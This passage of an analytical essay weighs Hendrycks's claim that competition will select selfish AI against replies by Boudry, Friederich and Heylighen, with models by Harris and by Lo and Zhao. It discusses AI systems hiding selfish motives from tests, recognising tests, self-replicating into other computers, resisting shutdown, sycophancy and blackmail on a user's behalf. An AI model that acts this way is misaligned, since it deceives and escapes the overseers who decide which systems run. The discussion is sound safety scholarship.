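If rulers helped to decide which kinds of political body could compete, they may also decide what the competition is like. Alexander Wendt's "Anarchy is what states make of it" (1992) argues that they do. Waltz had treated self-help, in which each state relies on its own strength and distrusts the rest, as a consequence of anarchy. Wendt replied that anarchy alone doesn't imply it. Two strangers who meet have no government above them and no reason yet to be enemies. Each interprets the other's gestures, and after enough exchanges they learn to expect either hostility or friendship. Wendt pointed out that British and Soviet missiles could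 both reach the United States, but Americans worried only about the Soviet ones.

Wendt recognised that one predatory state among a hundred peaceful ones might force the rest to arm themselves or submit, even though none of them wanted to compete. This is close to the selection argument. He answered that the effect depends on when the predator arrives. If it arrives early, every state learns self-help from it. If the others have already come to regard an attack on one as an attack on all, they can resist it together and stay peaceful among themselves.

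In *Social Theory of International Politics* (1999), Wendt separated natural selection, in which states die, from cultural selection, in which they imitate and learn. He thought natural selection had become unimportant because most states now accept each other's right to exist. He also listed self-restraint among the things that could turn rivals into friends, since a state is more likely to trust a neighbour that has held back when it could have attacked.

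Realists answer that such trust is too risky. A state can see its neighbour's missiles but not its intentions, and a friendly government may lose the next election or fall in a coup. Dale Copeland made uncertainty about future intentions the centre of his reply to Wendt in 2000. A state that wrongly distrusts a peaceful neighbour wastes some money on weapons, but one that wrongly trusts an aggressor may not survive. In the same year, Waltz argued in *Structural Realism after the Cold War* that new weapons or a change in the number of great powers were only changes within the system. Realism would become obsolete only if the system itself changed so that states no longer had to look after themselves.

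The realist reply explains why states keep armies, but not why those armies differ so much. Canada has had a much more powerful neighbour for more than a century and hasn't tried to match it militarily. Because the future is uncertain, governments have to judge which dangers are likely, and Wendt tries to explain where those judgements come from. He says much less about what a government should do if both sides already see each other as hostile.

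### Germ weapons and the bomb

Arms control is a more direct test, since giving up a weapon is a constraint. President Nixon ended the American offensive biological weapons programme in 1969. The Biological Weapons Convention opened for signature in 1972 and banned the development, production and stockpiling of such weapons, but it had no inspectors. The Soviet Union signed it and then secretly built the largest biological weapons programme in history, much of it inside an ostensibly civilian organisation called Biopreparat. In 1979 anthrax escaped from a military plant in Sverdlovsk and killed at least 66 people. Soviet officials blamed bad meat, and Russia didn't admit that the military was responsible until 1992.

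The treaty clearly failed to remove the Soviet planners' incentive to cheat, because they could expect to get away with it. This supports the selection argument, since a rule without inspection constrained only those who were willing to obey it. However, the United States doesn't seem to have lost anything by obeying it through twenty years of intense rivalry. It already had nuclear weapons for deterrence, and germs are slow and hard to aim. The Soviet programme couldn't frighten an enemy who didn't know about it, and it did nothing to prevent the collapse of the Soviet Union in 1991. Since nobody fought a war with these weapons, we can't say what the cheating might have won.

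Nuclear weapons are a harder case because they are so useful. In 1963 President Kennedy feared that as many as 25 countries might have them by the 1970s, but only nine do today. The Non-Proliferation Treaty, in force since 1970, requires members without nuclear weapons to accept inspections. The United States has also used protection and threats to stop their spread. For instance, it promised to defend South Korea and Taiwan, and pressed both to abandon secret weapons programmes. An ally that built a bomb could lose American protection, which gave it a reason not to build one even though its rivalry with its neighbours continued.

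Some countries have probably suffered for their restraint. Ukraine, which never had full control of the Soviet warheads on its territory, gave them up in the 1990s in return for assurances that Russia later broke. North Korea left the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, tested a bomb in 2006 and has survived. The treaty also lets the five countries that had tested weapons before 1967 keep them, so it is mostly a case of strong states restraining weaker ones.

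The 1972 treaty in which the United States and the Soviet Union limited their missile defences is a better example of restraint between the strongest states. Each feared that if both built defences, both would also build more missiles to get through them. Each could check the other's compliance by satellite, because the large radars that such defences need are hard to hide. The treaty lasted thirty years, through some of the worst periods of the Cold War. The United States withdrew in 2002, when its old rival was far weaker, so intense competition can't have ended it.

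### The United States and China

Hendrycks imagines military leaders who would accept a 10 per cent chance of losing control of their AI systems if the alternative was certain defeat. Such leaders could be perfectly sensible. Let *V* be how much better it is to avoid defeat than to suffer it, *L* how much worse losing control is than defeat, and *q* the chance of defeat if they hold back. If the systems prevent defeat whenever they stay under control, the leaders do better to use them when

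0.9*V* − 0.1*L* > (1 − *q*)*V*, or *L* < (10*q* − 1)*V*.

When defeat is certain, the gamble is worth taking unless losing control is more than nine times as bad, on this scale, as defeat. When the chance of defeat is one in two, the threshold falls to four times, and when it is one in ten, the gamble makes no sense even if losing control is no worse than defeat. The example therefore depends heavily on the assumption that defeat is certain. If both sides take the gamble and their risks are independent, there is a 19 per cent chance that at least one loses control, and neither may have gained ground on the other.

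The first of Dafoe's conditions largely holds between the United States and China. Colin Kahl, a former senior Pentagon official, said in a discussion published by the Carnegie Endowment that China is the only country with the military, economic, diplomatic and technological means to displace the United States. But both have nuclear weapons, so neither can do to the other what Perry did to Japan. The loser would more likely lose a war over Taiwan, or lose influence, than cease to exist. That could change if AI helped one side find the other's submarines or disable its missiles before launch.

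It is less clear whether military AI gives a large advantage. Jon Lindsay, in *War Is from Mars, AI Is from Venus* (2023), argues that the conditions that make AI profitable in business may be missing in war. A shop can learn from millions of similar purchases, but wars are rare and the enemy tries to be unpredictable. His argument applies less to cyber operations, where machines can practise on software similar to what they will attack. Armed forces may also overestimate what they are buying. *On Optimism About New Military Technologies* describes how programme managers who need money, services that compete for budgets and a "can-do" culture push American forecasts upwards. Leaders who believe such forecasts about a rival's weapons will set *q* too high, and may take Hendrycks's gamble when they shouldn't.

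The advantage may also be slow to arrive. *Engines of Power* (Ding and Dafoe, 2023) compares AI with electricity, which took decades to transform armed forces and most helped those that could draw on a broad civilian industry. If AI follows the same pattern, a country that delays one risky weapon for a year or two to test it shouldn't fall far behind, provided its civilian industry stays strong. Software spreads faster than generators and wiring, though, so the comparison may be too reassuring.

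The United States and China have agreed on very little that would protect a country that held back. In November 2024 Joe Biden and Xi Jinping affirmed that humans, not AI, should control the decision to use nuclear weapons. After Donald Trump met Xi in September 2026, the United States announced a channel for AI incidents and a "Super Intelligence Dialogue", with the next exchange due by November (*U.S. and China agree to 'super intelligence' dialogue amid AI tensions*, Axios, 2026). China's statement called the dialogue the "China-U.S. AI Dialogue" (*China, US agree on trade, AI cooperation*, The Express Tribune, 2026).

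An incident channel could stop one side from mistaking an accident for an attack, which is valuable whoever is ahead, but it doesn't reduce the reward for building a reckless system. Washington and Moscow set up their hotline in 1963, nine years before they signed their first treaties limiting long-range missiles and missile defences. By then, satellites could do much of the checking. Satellites can also find a large data centre, but their images don't show what limits apply to the software inside.

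## Hendrycks's argument that natural selection will favour selfish AI

Firms and states compete by building AI systems, and the systems themselves compete to be used and copied. In his 2023 paper, Hendrycks argues that this competition among systems will shape their behaviour, whatever their designers intend. His two main premises are that natural selection may become a dominant force in AI development and that natural selection tends to produce selfish behaviour. If both are true, the most influential AI agents will probably be selfish. Some developers may build altruistic agents, but he expects others to build less altruistic ones that outcompete them. He thinks one can predict this without knowing how future systems will work, just as astronomers predicted eclipses before anyone fully understood gravity.

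### Whether AI systems evolve

Hendrycks first argues that AI systems meet Lewontin's conditions of variation, retention and differential fitness. He expects them to vary because armies, companies and private users want different things from them, and because several different systems working together usually make fewer mistakes than one. Each generation will resemble the last because developers reuse what worked before, even when they train a system from scratch. Systems will differ in fitness because people copy some more than others.

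Boudry and Friederich accept that AI systems can meet these conditions. Hendrycks says that languages, musical genres and car designs meet them too, so meeting them isn't ominous in itself. He points out that a car design isn't an agent and that a political party can't exist without people, whereas AI agents might one day survive without us. This difference explains why it would matter if AI evolved in a bad direction, but not why AI would evolve that way.

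Hendrycks says that once the conditions hold, the only question left is how intense the selection will be. He expects it to be intense if there are many kinds of AI, fierce competition and very short generations. A human generation takes decades, but software could go through several in minutes. The intensity of selection doesn't determine which traits it favours, though. If regulators remove lawbreaking agents faster than customers order new ones, shorter generations only make law-abiding agents predominate sooner.

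Hendrycks names some traits that he thinks would help an AI spread. One is being useful, though seeming useful can also work, because people who reward a system for answers they believe may teach it to tell them what they want to hear. Being hard to switch off also helps. A company will more readily give up a system that it can turn off in a moment than one on which its daily operations depend, even if neither system planned anything. Internet Explorer, which Hendrycks uses to illustrate evolution outside biology, had a similar advantage, because Microsoft stopped users from removing it and required it for certain websites. This only delayed its end, as people still left it for better browsers and Microsoft issued the final version in 2022.

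### What "selfish" covers

Hendrycks uses "selfishness" to mean behaviour that helps an agent spread its own information, often at the expense of others. Information here is whatever gets copied, such as genes or code. An agent can be selfish in this sense without intending to be. Male lions kill cubs fathered by other males, which makes the mothers ready to mate again sooner, and cuckoos leave their eggs for other birds to raise. Neither animal knows anything about genetics, but both behave as if they were trying to spread their genes.

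The examples in an appendix to the paper show how broad the definition is. A chatbot counts as selfish if it is so charming that its users can't bear to lose it, or if it says "ouch!" and people hesitate to turn it off. A program that does someone's job and leaves them unemployed is also selfish, even if it has no concept of humans. So is a program that helps engineers build systems that are more capable but harder to understand. An AI that makes sacrifices for similar AIs but not for people counts too, because it is helping information like its own. By the same reasoning, a worker bee that dies stinging an intruder is altruistic as an individual but selfish as a carrier of information she shares with the hive.

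By this standard, the spreadsheets that replaced bookkeepers were selfish. An assistant that sells well because it is honest and obedient also spreads its own information. Calling it selfish seems wrong, but only the phrase "at the expense of others" could exclude it, and Hendrycks says only that selfish behaviour is often at the expense of others. If that condition is optional, his claim that selection favours selfish AIs comes close to saying that the AIs that spread will be those whose behaviour makes them spread.

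The paper's warnings depend on a narrower meaning of "selfish", in which AIs have "no motivation to cooperate with humans", deceive their operators and try to gain power. Yet Hendrycks explains in the appendix that selfishness in his broad sense doesn't entail seeking power or even self-preservation. An agent may spread its information better by giving its resources to offspring or by dying to save its relatives. To show that selection will make AI dangerous, he therefore needs evidence that deceiving people or escaping their control helps an AI get copied.

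### From Deep Blue to deep learning

Part of his evidence is the history of AI since 1997, when IBM's Deep Blue beat the world chess champion Garry Kasparov. Deep Blue searched more than 200 million moves a second. Its engineers could inspect its explicit rules and understood what each of its separate components did. Twenty years later, AlphaZero learned chess by playing against itself, starting with only the rules. Within two hours it could beat typical human players, and it soon became far stronger than Deep Blue, but nobody could tell why it chose a move. Language models learned from text with still less human design and gained abilities that their developers hadn't planned. Hendrycks adds that researchers used to talk about "designing" AI and now talk about "steering" it. He concludes that competition for performance has led the field to give up transparency, modularity and mathematical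 guarantees.

Chess fits his argument even more closely than the example he describes. The developers of Stockfish, a leading chess program, test proposed changes by having versions of the program play each other thousands of times, and they mostly keep the changes that win. They added a neural network for judging positions in 2020 and removed the last of the hand-written rules for doing so in 2024. Selecting on results alone eliminated the rules that people could read, though this harmed no one.

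The rest of the history is less one-sided. Deep Blue couldn't have told anyone how to make a bomb, because it could only play chess. ChatGPT's developers added a constraint to stop it from doing so, which users got round by tricking it. Obedience has also been good for business. In 2022 OpenAI trained versions of its GPT-3 model to follow instructions, and people preferred the answers of a version with about a hundredth as many parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model) to those of the full-sized original. So competition has made AI systems harder to understand while rewarding developers who made them do as users ask. Hendrycks's argument that agents with weaker side-constraints have more options concerns a third property, which is whether a system will refuse to do something profitable but wrong.

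### Altruism between people and machines

Animals often help each other. Hendrycks examines the mechanisms that sustain this altruism and argues that most of them would not lead evolving AIs to help people.

Reciprocity works when each side expects something in return, either from the one it helped or from others who hear about it. Hendrycks thinks that AIs far more capable than us would gain little from our help, and compares our position to that of ravens, with which people rarely cooperate. This would take some time to become true, because people have a great deal to offer an AI as long as they own the data centres and decide which systems may run in them. The argument applies after people have lost that control, and a separate argument is needed to explain how they would lose it.

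Kin selection favours helping relatives because they are likely to carry the same genes. According to Hamilton's rule, a gene for helping spreads when

*rb* > *c*,

where *r* is how closely helper and recipient are related, *b* is the benefit to the recipient and *c* is the cost to the helper, both measured in offspring. Full siblings have an *r* of one half, so giving up one offspring pays, in genetic terms, if it brings a sibling more than two. (Hendrycks states the inequality the wrong way round, but his conclusion doesn't depend on the slip.) Between a person and a program, *r* is roughly zero, and no benefit is large enough. Between two exact copies of a program it is one, so they should help each other whenever the benefit exceeds the cost. Hendrycks therefore expects kin selection to make AIs favour each other over us.

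Group selection has a similar drawback. A group whose members cooperate may defeat one whose members don't, but a group of AIs that included people would lose to an AI-only group unless the people contributed something. Cooperation within a group also may not extend to outsiders. Chimpanzees that are generous within their troop, for example, can be merciless towards those outside it.

Hendrycks argues that very intelligent AIs would avoid harming people on moral grounds only if three things are true: reason can discover moral truths, those truths are good for humans, and AIs that know them will act on them. Even if each were 80 per cent likely and independent of the others, there would be only about a 50 per cent chance that all three were true. He also points out that an AI might correctly apply a moral theory that people wouldn't enjoy living under. A utilitarian AI might replace us with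 digital minds on the grounds that they could be happy using less space and energy.

These are good reasons not to expect kindness from AIs that control their own reproduction. However, dogs became gentle without being our close relatives or learning ethics, largely because people chose which dogs would breed.

### Breeding, and going feral

Boudry and Friederich argue that the example of dogs shows where Hendrycks's argument goes wrong. In his premises, natural selection means only that Lewontin's conditions hold, and dog breeding meets them as well as evolution in the wild does. But when he infers that the winners will be selfish, he relies on what selection does in the wild, where nobody chooses the winners with a purpose in mind. They call this blind selection, and argue that Hendrycks has moved from one meaning to the other without noticing. They say that whether to call breeding "natural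 selection" is only a question of words, but that the difference between breeding and blind selection is crucial to a prediction about selfishness.

Darwin opened *On the Origin of Species* by showing how much breeders could achieve through selection. People developed many dog breeds by selecting for meekness and obedience over generations. A dog that bit its owner was likely to be killed or kept from breeding, so selfish behaviour reduced its fitness. People bred fighting dogs for the opposite temperament, so the result depended on what the breeders wanted.

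Boudry and Friederich, borrowing a definition from biology, call a population domesticated if humans control which of its members reproduce. House cats are only partly domesticated, since most choose their own mates. AI systems are currently thoroughly domesticated, because people decide which ones to develop, release and replace. GPT-4 did not produce GPT-5 by making slightly altered copies of itself that competed in the wild. If an AI system began to copy itself without human supervision, it would have gone feral, like a farm animal that escapes and breeds on its own.

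Domesticated AI systems could still be very dangerous, for example if an army had full control over their reproduction and selected them for how efficiently they killed. Boudry and Friederich claim only that domestication gives us no reason to expect selfishness by default. They agree with Hendrycks that undomesticated AIs would probably come to seek dominance and resist being switched off if they competed for many generations over computing power and money, and copied themselves with variations. The computer scientist Pedro Domingos imagined this kind of competition in a walled jungle the size of a small country, where millions of robots fight for control of the factory that makes more of them.

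Foresight could still guide AI evolution even if humans lost control. Boudry and Friederich argue that highly intelligent AIs would probably direct their own evolution according to a plan, instead of leaving it to chance. They may be right that this wouldn't be blind selection, but the AIs would then be the breeders. As with dogs, the outcome would depend on what the breeder wants, so we would still need to know what these AIs wanted for their successors and whether their plans included us.

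### Agents that hide their motives

A clever AI might also deceive its designers. Hendrycks notes that people have punished aggression and cheating for thousands of generations without removing them, because many offenders behave well when somebody is watching. Boudry and Friederich reply that an AI has to be selfish already to hide its selfishness, so the explanation may be circular. They add that the process would be Darwinian only if the deception built up over many generations without the designers managing to select against it.

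The charge of circularity seems too strong. Selection acts on traits that some individuals already have, and a fault in training might make some agents selfish. Suppose that 900 of 1,000 agents are obedient, 90 are openly selfish and 10 are selfish but hide it. A test removes nine tenths of the openly selfish agents in each generation but never detects the hidden ones. After two generations, the test has removed most of the selfish agents, but all ten hidden ones remain, along with about one that is openly selfish.

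But the ten still make up only about 1 per cent of the agents, because passing the test just puts them level with the obedient ones. To take over, they also need to do better than the obedient agents at something that gets them copied. If their numbers grow by 5 per cent more per generation, they match the obedient agents in number after about 92 generations. If each generation were a new commercial model that took months to build, Boudry and Friederich could reasonably doubt that developers would miss this. If agents produced a new generation every hour, the same growth would take less than four days.

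### Breeders under pressure

Hendrycks anticipated the objection about breeding. In the appendix, he says that he doesn't distinguish artificial from natural selection because people who are nominally in control of AI often have little real choice. A developer who accepts worse performance to breed for safety may lose to one who doesn't. The developer therefore selects whatever keeps the company competitive, and he thinks this is easily interpreted as natural selection. On this view, he writes, "nearly all industrial AI development is proceeding by natural selection". He adds that people may come to depend on a system so heavily that they can no longer breed it out, just as nobody could now shut down the internet and build a more secure one.

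This point is a good answer to the view that human values will prevail simply because humans do the choosing. The New York garages that passed dirty cars also had human owners, some of whom probably disliked doing it. The same point explains why Hendrycks thinks AI could become selfish long before any system goes feral.

This is an incomplete answer to Boudry and Friederich, though. If customers insisted on docile AI, the companies competing to supply it would also be selecting what keeps them competitive, so on Hendrycks's view docility would have evolved by natural selection. The same would be true of ruthlessness if customers wanted ruthless AI. If "natural selection" includes every choice that people make under competition, we can't infer which traits will win from the fact that it is happening. Hendrycks still has to show that competition rewards selfishness in particular, and that again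 depends on the premise that dropping a constraint improves an actor's chances.

His best reason for believing it is still that people see an AI's results but not its methods, so they may copy a system that succeeds by breaking the law. This suggests that Boudry and Friederich distinguish too sharply between blind and sighted selection, since a breeder can see some traits clearly and miss others altogether. Darwin made the same point in a passage they quote: "Man can act only on external and visible characters."

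Engineers don't understand the inner workings of their systems, but Boudry and Friederich reply that this has always been true of breeding. People improved crops and animals for thousands of years without knowing about DNA. They acknowledge that the results were sometimes poisonous, and give potatoes as one example. In the 1960s, American breeders developed the Lenape potato, selecting it with plenty of foresight for how well it fried. It made excellent crisps but also contained dangerous amounts of a natural toxin, and the breeders withdrew it in 1970.

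Hendrycks tells a story about a dog in Paris that pulled a drowning child out of the Seine in 1908 and got a steak as a reward. The dog went on to rescue several more children, for more steaks, before people discovered that it was pushing them in. The dog learned this behaviour within its lifetime, so it isn't an example of selection, but anyone who bred rescue dogs according to how many rescues they made could end up selecting for dogs that push children in.

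### What the selector can see

Tyler Cowen's complaint that Hendrycks offered verbal arguments instead of a formal model is fair here, because even a small model makes the disagreement clearer. Give each AI agent three scores: *r* for the results that buyers see, *c* for how firmly it keeps a constraint, and *t* for how well it does on a safety test. Scale each score so that its average is 0 and its standard deviation is 1. Let an agent's fitness be

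*w* = 1 + 0.1*r* + *bt*,

where 0.1 is the weight that results have in deciding which agents people copy, and *b* is the weight of the test. If copying is perfect, the Price equation gives the change in the average constraint, *C*, after one generation:

Δ*C* = 0.1 × Cov(*r*, *c*) + *b* × Cov(*t*, *c*).

Because of the scaling, these covariances are correlations. Suppose that less constrained agents tend to get better results, as Hendrycks expects, and that the correlation between *r* and *c* is −0.3. If nobody uses the test, the average constraint falls by 0.03 standard deviations per generation. Buyers who care only about results would cause this decline even if they had never thought about the constraint. To reverse it, *b* multiplied by the correlation between test and constraint must exceed 0.03.

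| Correlation between the test and the constraint | Weight the test needs | Compared with the weight of results |
|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | more than 0.03 | 30% |
| 0.5 | more than 0.06 | 60% |
| 0.1 | more than 0.30 | 300% |
| 0 | no weight is enough | – |

Dog breeders are near the top of the table because bites are hard to hide. They can breed a fairly gentle dog while mostly selecting for something else, such as hunting or herding. If AI agents learn to recognise tests and behave well only during them, their developers move towards the bottom of the table. Developers who care a great deal about safety may then still breed it out, because the test behaviour they reward has little to do with safety.

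The equation is the same whether a customer, a regulator or a famine does the selecting, so Hendrycks is right that calling selection "artificial" makes no difference to how it works. But Boudry and Friederich are right that the outcome depends on what the selectors reward. In the model, Hendrycks's prediction depends heavily on the correlation between results and constraint, for which −0.3 is only an illustrative figure. If clients gave their best work to agents they could trust, the correlation might be positive, and buyers who looked only at results would strengthen the constraint without meaning to.

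### Selected to please

Customers may also reward submission directly. Heylighen (2026), in *The Evolutionary Origin of Values*, argues that AI has evolved under pressure to be useful to people, which makes it the opposite of selfish. An animal has to keep itself alive, and evolution has given it ways to judge what helps or harms it. A bitter taste, for example, makes it spit out a berry that might be poisonous. A language model has no such concern for itself. If the electricity fails, the model does nothing and data centre staff restore the supply. In Heylighen's view, nothing in the training or selection of today's AI would give it a desire for power. He thinks AI is instead selected for being "submissive, or sycophantic", and that the danger lies in chatbots that agree with people who are losing touch with reality.

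Heylighen cites Boudry and Friederich in support, but Hendrycks also expected sycophancy, and lists it among the ways an AI might seem more useful than it is. On his definition, a chatbot that keeps its users by flattering them into delusion is selfish, because it spreads at their expense. Heylighen and Hendrycks therefore describe the same behaviour but give it opposite names. Their real disagreement is over whether a machine bred to please people would also come to resist them, and flattery alone is poor evidence that it would.

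An AI that submits to its user may still harm other people. In Heylighen's example, someone is about to lose their job, and an AI that wants to help looks for compromising information with which to blackmail the boss. Such an AI would be perfectly loyal, and some customers might pay more for it. In the New York emissions tests, the garage likewise pleased the driver while the public breathed the fumes. Heylighen expects developers to prevent obvious abuses like blackmail with guardrails, training that makes a model refuse unethical requests. That may well be technically possible, but the selection argument is about whether a developer can keep guardrails that turn away paying customers when its rivals don't have them.

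Heylighen's argument from usefulness also applies only while usefulness decides which systems get copied. He recognises this in his conclusion, where he warns against selecting AI agents for their ability to grow and reproduce independently. Such agents might compete with people for electricity, and if their copies varied, the ones that copied themselves most would take over. He cites a 2026 article in PNAS on this danger. So Heylighen, like Boudry and Friederich, rejects Hendrycks's forecast for AI that people control but largely accepts it for AI that reproduces on its own.

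### Consciences, a Leviathan and regulation

Hendrycks discusses countermeasures at length in the paper. He doesn't think any one of them would be enough, but hopes that several together would cover each other's gaps.

One is an artificial conscience, a separate module that examines the actions an agent is considering and blocks the immoral ones. Unlike a test, it would keep working when nobody was watching. Hendrycks and colleagues tried the idea in 2021 on agents playing text adventure games, and found that it reduced harmful behaviour without making the agents worse at the games. That result is a small piece of evidence against the second premise, though it may not apply to markets where the harmful action is the profitable one. Hendrycks also warns that selection could work around an internal safeguard by favouring agents that deceive themselves. Even an AI that could only tell the truth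 would give no warning of a dangerous plan that it believed to be safe. To show how readily people deceive themselves, he cites a survey in which 94 per cent of academics placed themselves in the top half of their field.

Hendrycks proposes an "AI Leviathan" to deal with the AIs that slip through, named after the state in Thomas Hobbes's political philosophy. Many AIs, with help from people, would band together to stop any one of them from seizing power. He bases this on the anthropologist Christopher Boehm's argument that early humans avoided domination by strong individuals because the weaker ones joined forces and had weapons. Hendrycks says this arrangement could let AIs "domesticate other AIs", so one of his own remedies is domestication, the process that Boudry and Friederich cite against him.

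The Leviathan fails if one AI becomes stronger than all the others combined, or if the AIs combine against people. To prevent this, Hendrycks suggests making AIs depend on us to function. He compares this to the algae that live inside corals and, in exchange for shelter, pass on up to 90 per cent of the organic material they make. But he expects selection to work against this dependence, because AIs that didn't need people would be more efficient. An AI that stopped depending on people would in effect have dropped a constraint, and something would have to keep it from benefiting.

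Hendrycks wants governments to regulate AI as they regulate aviation, but to write the rules before accidents happen instead of after. He also recommends international agreements, and points out that rival states have managed to make treaties about nuclear, chemical and biological weapons. He advises against giving AIs any rights for the next several decades, and against building AIs that can suffer or might deserve rights. He argues that rights would limit people's ability to influence which AIs spread. Boudry and Friederich similarly write that humans must always stay in control of AI reproduction.

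### A conditional argument with a demanding condition

These remedies, like his appeals to governments, fit the conditional reading. Hendrycks allows that altruistic AIs might be the fittest, or that people might control AI's fitness forever, but calls these outcomes unlikely "by default". He also writes that people can "escape and thwart Darwinian logic" now that they know about the process. In context, his remark that some misalignment is inevitable means that people will have to live with imperfect AI and keep correcting it. He makes the remark in a table where the opposing view is that any misalignment means doom.

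Hendrycks also does not think we should obey evolution. Some prominent technologists have welcomed the idea that AI will replace humanity as the next stage of cosmic development. Hendrycks finds this deeply alarming and accuses many of them of confusing evolution with progress. He argues that evolution also produced parasites, and that a world of AIs in permanent conflict might be as bad for the AIs as for us.

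So Hendrycks holds the conditional reading, but his condition is stricter than it needs to be. He asks companies and nations for unprecedented cooperation to "extinguish competitive pressures". In the model with the safety test, competition can continue as long as regulators and buyers give the test enough weight and prevent cheating on it. Hendrycks seems to recognise this elsewhere, since he remarks in his list of things that evolve that regulations can influence a car design's fitness. A good law works by changing what selection favours, so it is misleading to describe it as "thwarting" natural selection.

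Hendrycks could repeat his point that governments compete too, and add that a company whose system narrowly fails a test may look for an easier one. The argument then depends on how strong these pressures are, which can't be determined from Lewontin's conditions. Boudry and Friederich are more hopeful about consumers and regulation, but they admit that nobody can predict exactly which pressures will shape future AI. They also concede that rules are harder to write for AI than for reactors or aircraft, because engineers know most of the ways a reactor can fail, while a general-purpose AI could cause harm in ways nobody has thought of.

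## Models and experiments on selection among AI systems

Lewontin's conditions leave open which traits competition will favour in AI, so researchers have begun to build mathematical models and run experiments. Each needs a selection rule to determine which systems or behaviours get copied. Researchers can base the rule on observation, for example by recording which of two chatbots real customers prefer. So far they have mostly chosen the rule themselves, in which case their results show what would happen if real competition worked that way.

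### Breeders and ecosystems

*Evolvable AI* (Müller, Steels and Szathmáry, PNAS, 2026) describes two ways AI might evolve. In "breeder" scenarios, people set the criteria for success and control reproduction, which Boudry and Friederich call domestication. In "ecosystem" scenarios, nobody does either, and the systems that keep running and copying themselves in an open environment become common.

An AI in an ecosystem might also improve much faster than an animal. Open Forum's *The evolution of AI* compares this to how bacteria acquire antibiotic resistance by taking genes from unrelated bacteria. A language model could work out what it still needed to survive, find suitable code and add it to itself, without waiting for a lucky mutation. In a press release from the HUN-REN Centre for Ecological Research, the three scientists recommend centralised human control over AI reproduction and say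 this control must be "absolute and complete".

Boudry replied in the same journal that uncontrolled evolution would be a serious threat, but that Müller, Steels and Szathmáry had exaggerated how close it was. Their *Reply to Boudry* (2026) answers that breeding can go wrong too. A breeder of complex AI has to judge it by its behaviour, and behavioural tests usually miss rare catastrophic failures. If a system fails disastrously once in a million uses, 10,000 test runs have a 99 per cent chance of missing the fault. They add that a deceptive system could gain influence over people and use it to acquire the means to reproduce on its own, so a breeder scenario could turn into an ecosystem.

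Müller and colleagues also cite experiments in which AI systems copied themselves without explicit instructions, or broke into other computers and installed copies there. These experiments show that some systems can reproduce, though they acknowledge that this ability did not evolve. To form an ecosystem, the copies would also have to meet Lewontin's conditions and keep finding computers to run on. The experiments did not measure which variants left more successors.

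Müller and colleagues base their view of how soon this might happen partly on the precautionary principle and partly on the fact that Hendrycks shares their intuition, but a regulator would need something more definite. Rana and Singh (2026), in *Evolvable AI needs operational risk thresholds*, find the distinction between breeders and ecosystems useful, but ask for measurable thresholds for when an AI deployment has become evolvable enough to need special controls.

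### Machines that design their successors

*A mathematical theory of evolution for self-designing AIs* (Harris, 2026) models a world between these two scenarios, where AI systems design their own successors but people still decide how much computing power each system's descendants receive.

Mutations in DNA are mostly small and random, and a later mutation can reverse an earlier one. Harris, a neuroscientist at University College London, replaces them with a tree of programs that never stops branching. Each program proposes successors with probabilities that depend on how the program works, and no program ever appears twice. The population changes from one generation to the next according to

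**y**(*t* + 1) = **QFy**(*t*).

Here **y** lists the number of copies of each program. **F**, which people control, multiplies each number by the program's fitness, which is the computing power that people allocate to its descendants. **Q** then divides the result among the successors that the program designs, and people do not control this division.

The biologist R. A. Fisher proved that average fitness can't fall when offspring are exact copies of their parents. But in Harris's model, if every program designs a single successor slightly worse than itself, average fitness may decline towards zero because there are no better programs to select.

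A program's own fitness may also be a poor predictor of its long-run success. Suppose program A has a fitness of 3 but all its descendants have a fitness of 1, while program B has a fitness of 1 and all its descendants have a fitness of 2. If each starts with one copy, A's line has three members in every later generation, while B's has one, then two, then four, overtaking A's in the third generation. Harris calls the long-run growth factor of a program's line its lineage exponent, which is 1 for A and 2 for B.

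He illustrates this with a program of fitness 1 that designs two successors with equal probability, one with a fitness of 1.5 and the other 0.5. Their own successors are better or worse by 0.25, and the size of the change halves with each later generation. Descendants of the better first successor make up 75 per cent of the population after two generations and 90 per cent after three. Most of those descendants are eventually outcompeted too, and only the line that improves at every step, with a fitness approaching 2, persists in the long run.

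Harris shows that average fitness approaches the highest reachable level if fitness has an upper limit and every program has at least some fixed chance of producing a "locked" copy, which has the same fitness and only ever copies itself. The locked copies keep good designs from disappearing. Without an upper limit, a new program may reproduce so much that its failed offspring make up most of the population, and this can happen repeatedly.

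Harris's result on deception bears most directly on the selection argument. He assumes that a program's fitness is the sum of what it gains by being capable and what it gains by deceiving the people who allocate computing power. If the two evolve independently, and his other assumptions hold, both rise to their maximum. Evaluators who reward apparent usefulness therefore end up with systems that are very useful and very deceptive.

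This conclusion follows from Harris's assumption that deception adds to fitness, which he makes without data on how people allocate computing power. If people caught deceivers often enough that deception lowered fitness on average, the same mathematics would favour honesty. Harris also leaves out communication between AI systems and the merging of code from different lines, although Müller and colleagues consider borrowed code one of the main reasons for concern.

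Harris suggests allocating computing power by performance on objective tasks, so that deceiving human judges would bring no advantage. He accepts that programs might still exploit flaws in the tasks. An older experiment shows how this can happen without anyone intending it. *The Surprising Creativity of Digital Evolution* (2020), by Joel Lehman and colleagues, describes how the computer scientist Charles Ofria tried to stop self-copying programs from evolving to copy themselves faster. He tested each mutant in a separate environment and removed those that copied themselves faster than their parents. Copying rates levelled off for a while, then rose again, because the programs had evolved not to copy themselves when given the test's inputs. When Ofria made those inputs look like the ordinary ones, programs evolved that used their faster method only part of the time, so some passed by luck.

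Ofria chose the test, but nobody designed the ways his programs got around it. The programs also had no motives they could hide, which weakens Boudry and Friederich's objection that an AI must already be selfish before it can conceal its selfishness.

### Alignment as insurance

Selection can also favour a constraint that is a disadvantage most of the time. In *The Coevolution and Coexistence of Humans and AI*, a draft dated November 2026, Lo and Zhao treat helping people as a kind of insurance for AI systems. Andrew Lo, a financial economist at MIT, had used a similar model to study how people come to take or avoid risks.

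A lineage in this model consists of many copies that run on shared software and infrastructure. Each copy either spends a fraction *c* of its resources on helping people, which Lo and Zhao call aligned behaviour, or spends everything on making more copies, which they call self-directed behaviour. Self-directed copies do better in ordinary generations. But in each generation, a shock such as an infrastructure failure disables the whole lineage with probability *p*. People then restore each aligned copy with probability *s* and each self-directed copy with probability 1 − *s*, so *s* measures how accurately they reward good behaviour.

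If people help only after shocks, a lineage in which a share *f* of the copies are aligned has the long-run growth rate

*p* log[(1 − *s*)*h* + *a* + *f*(2*s* − 1)*h*] + (1 − *p*) log[*m*(1 − *fc*)].

Here *m* is the number of successors a self-directed copy leaves in an ordinary generation. After a shock, a copy leaves *h* successors if people restore it, plus *a* more that the lineage can restore by itself. Logarithms appear because growth multiplies across generations, so a single generation without survivors ends the lineage, however well it did before.

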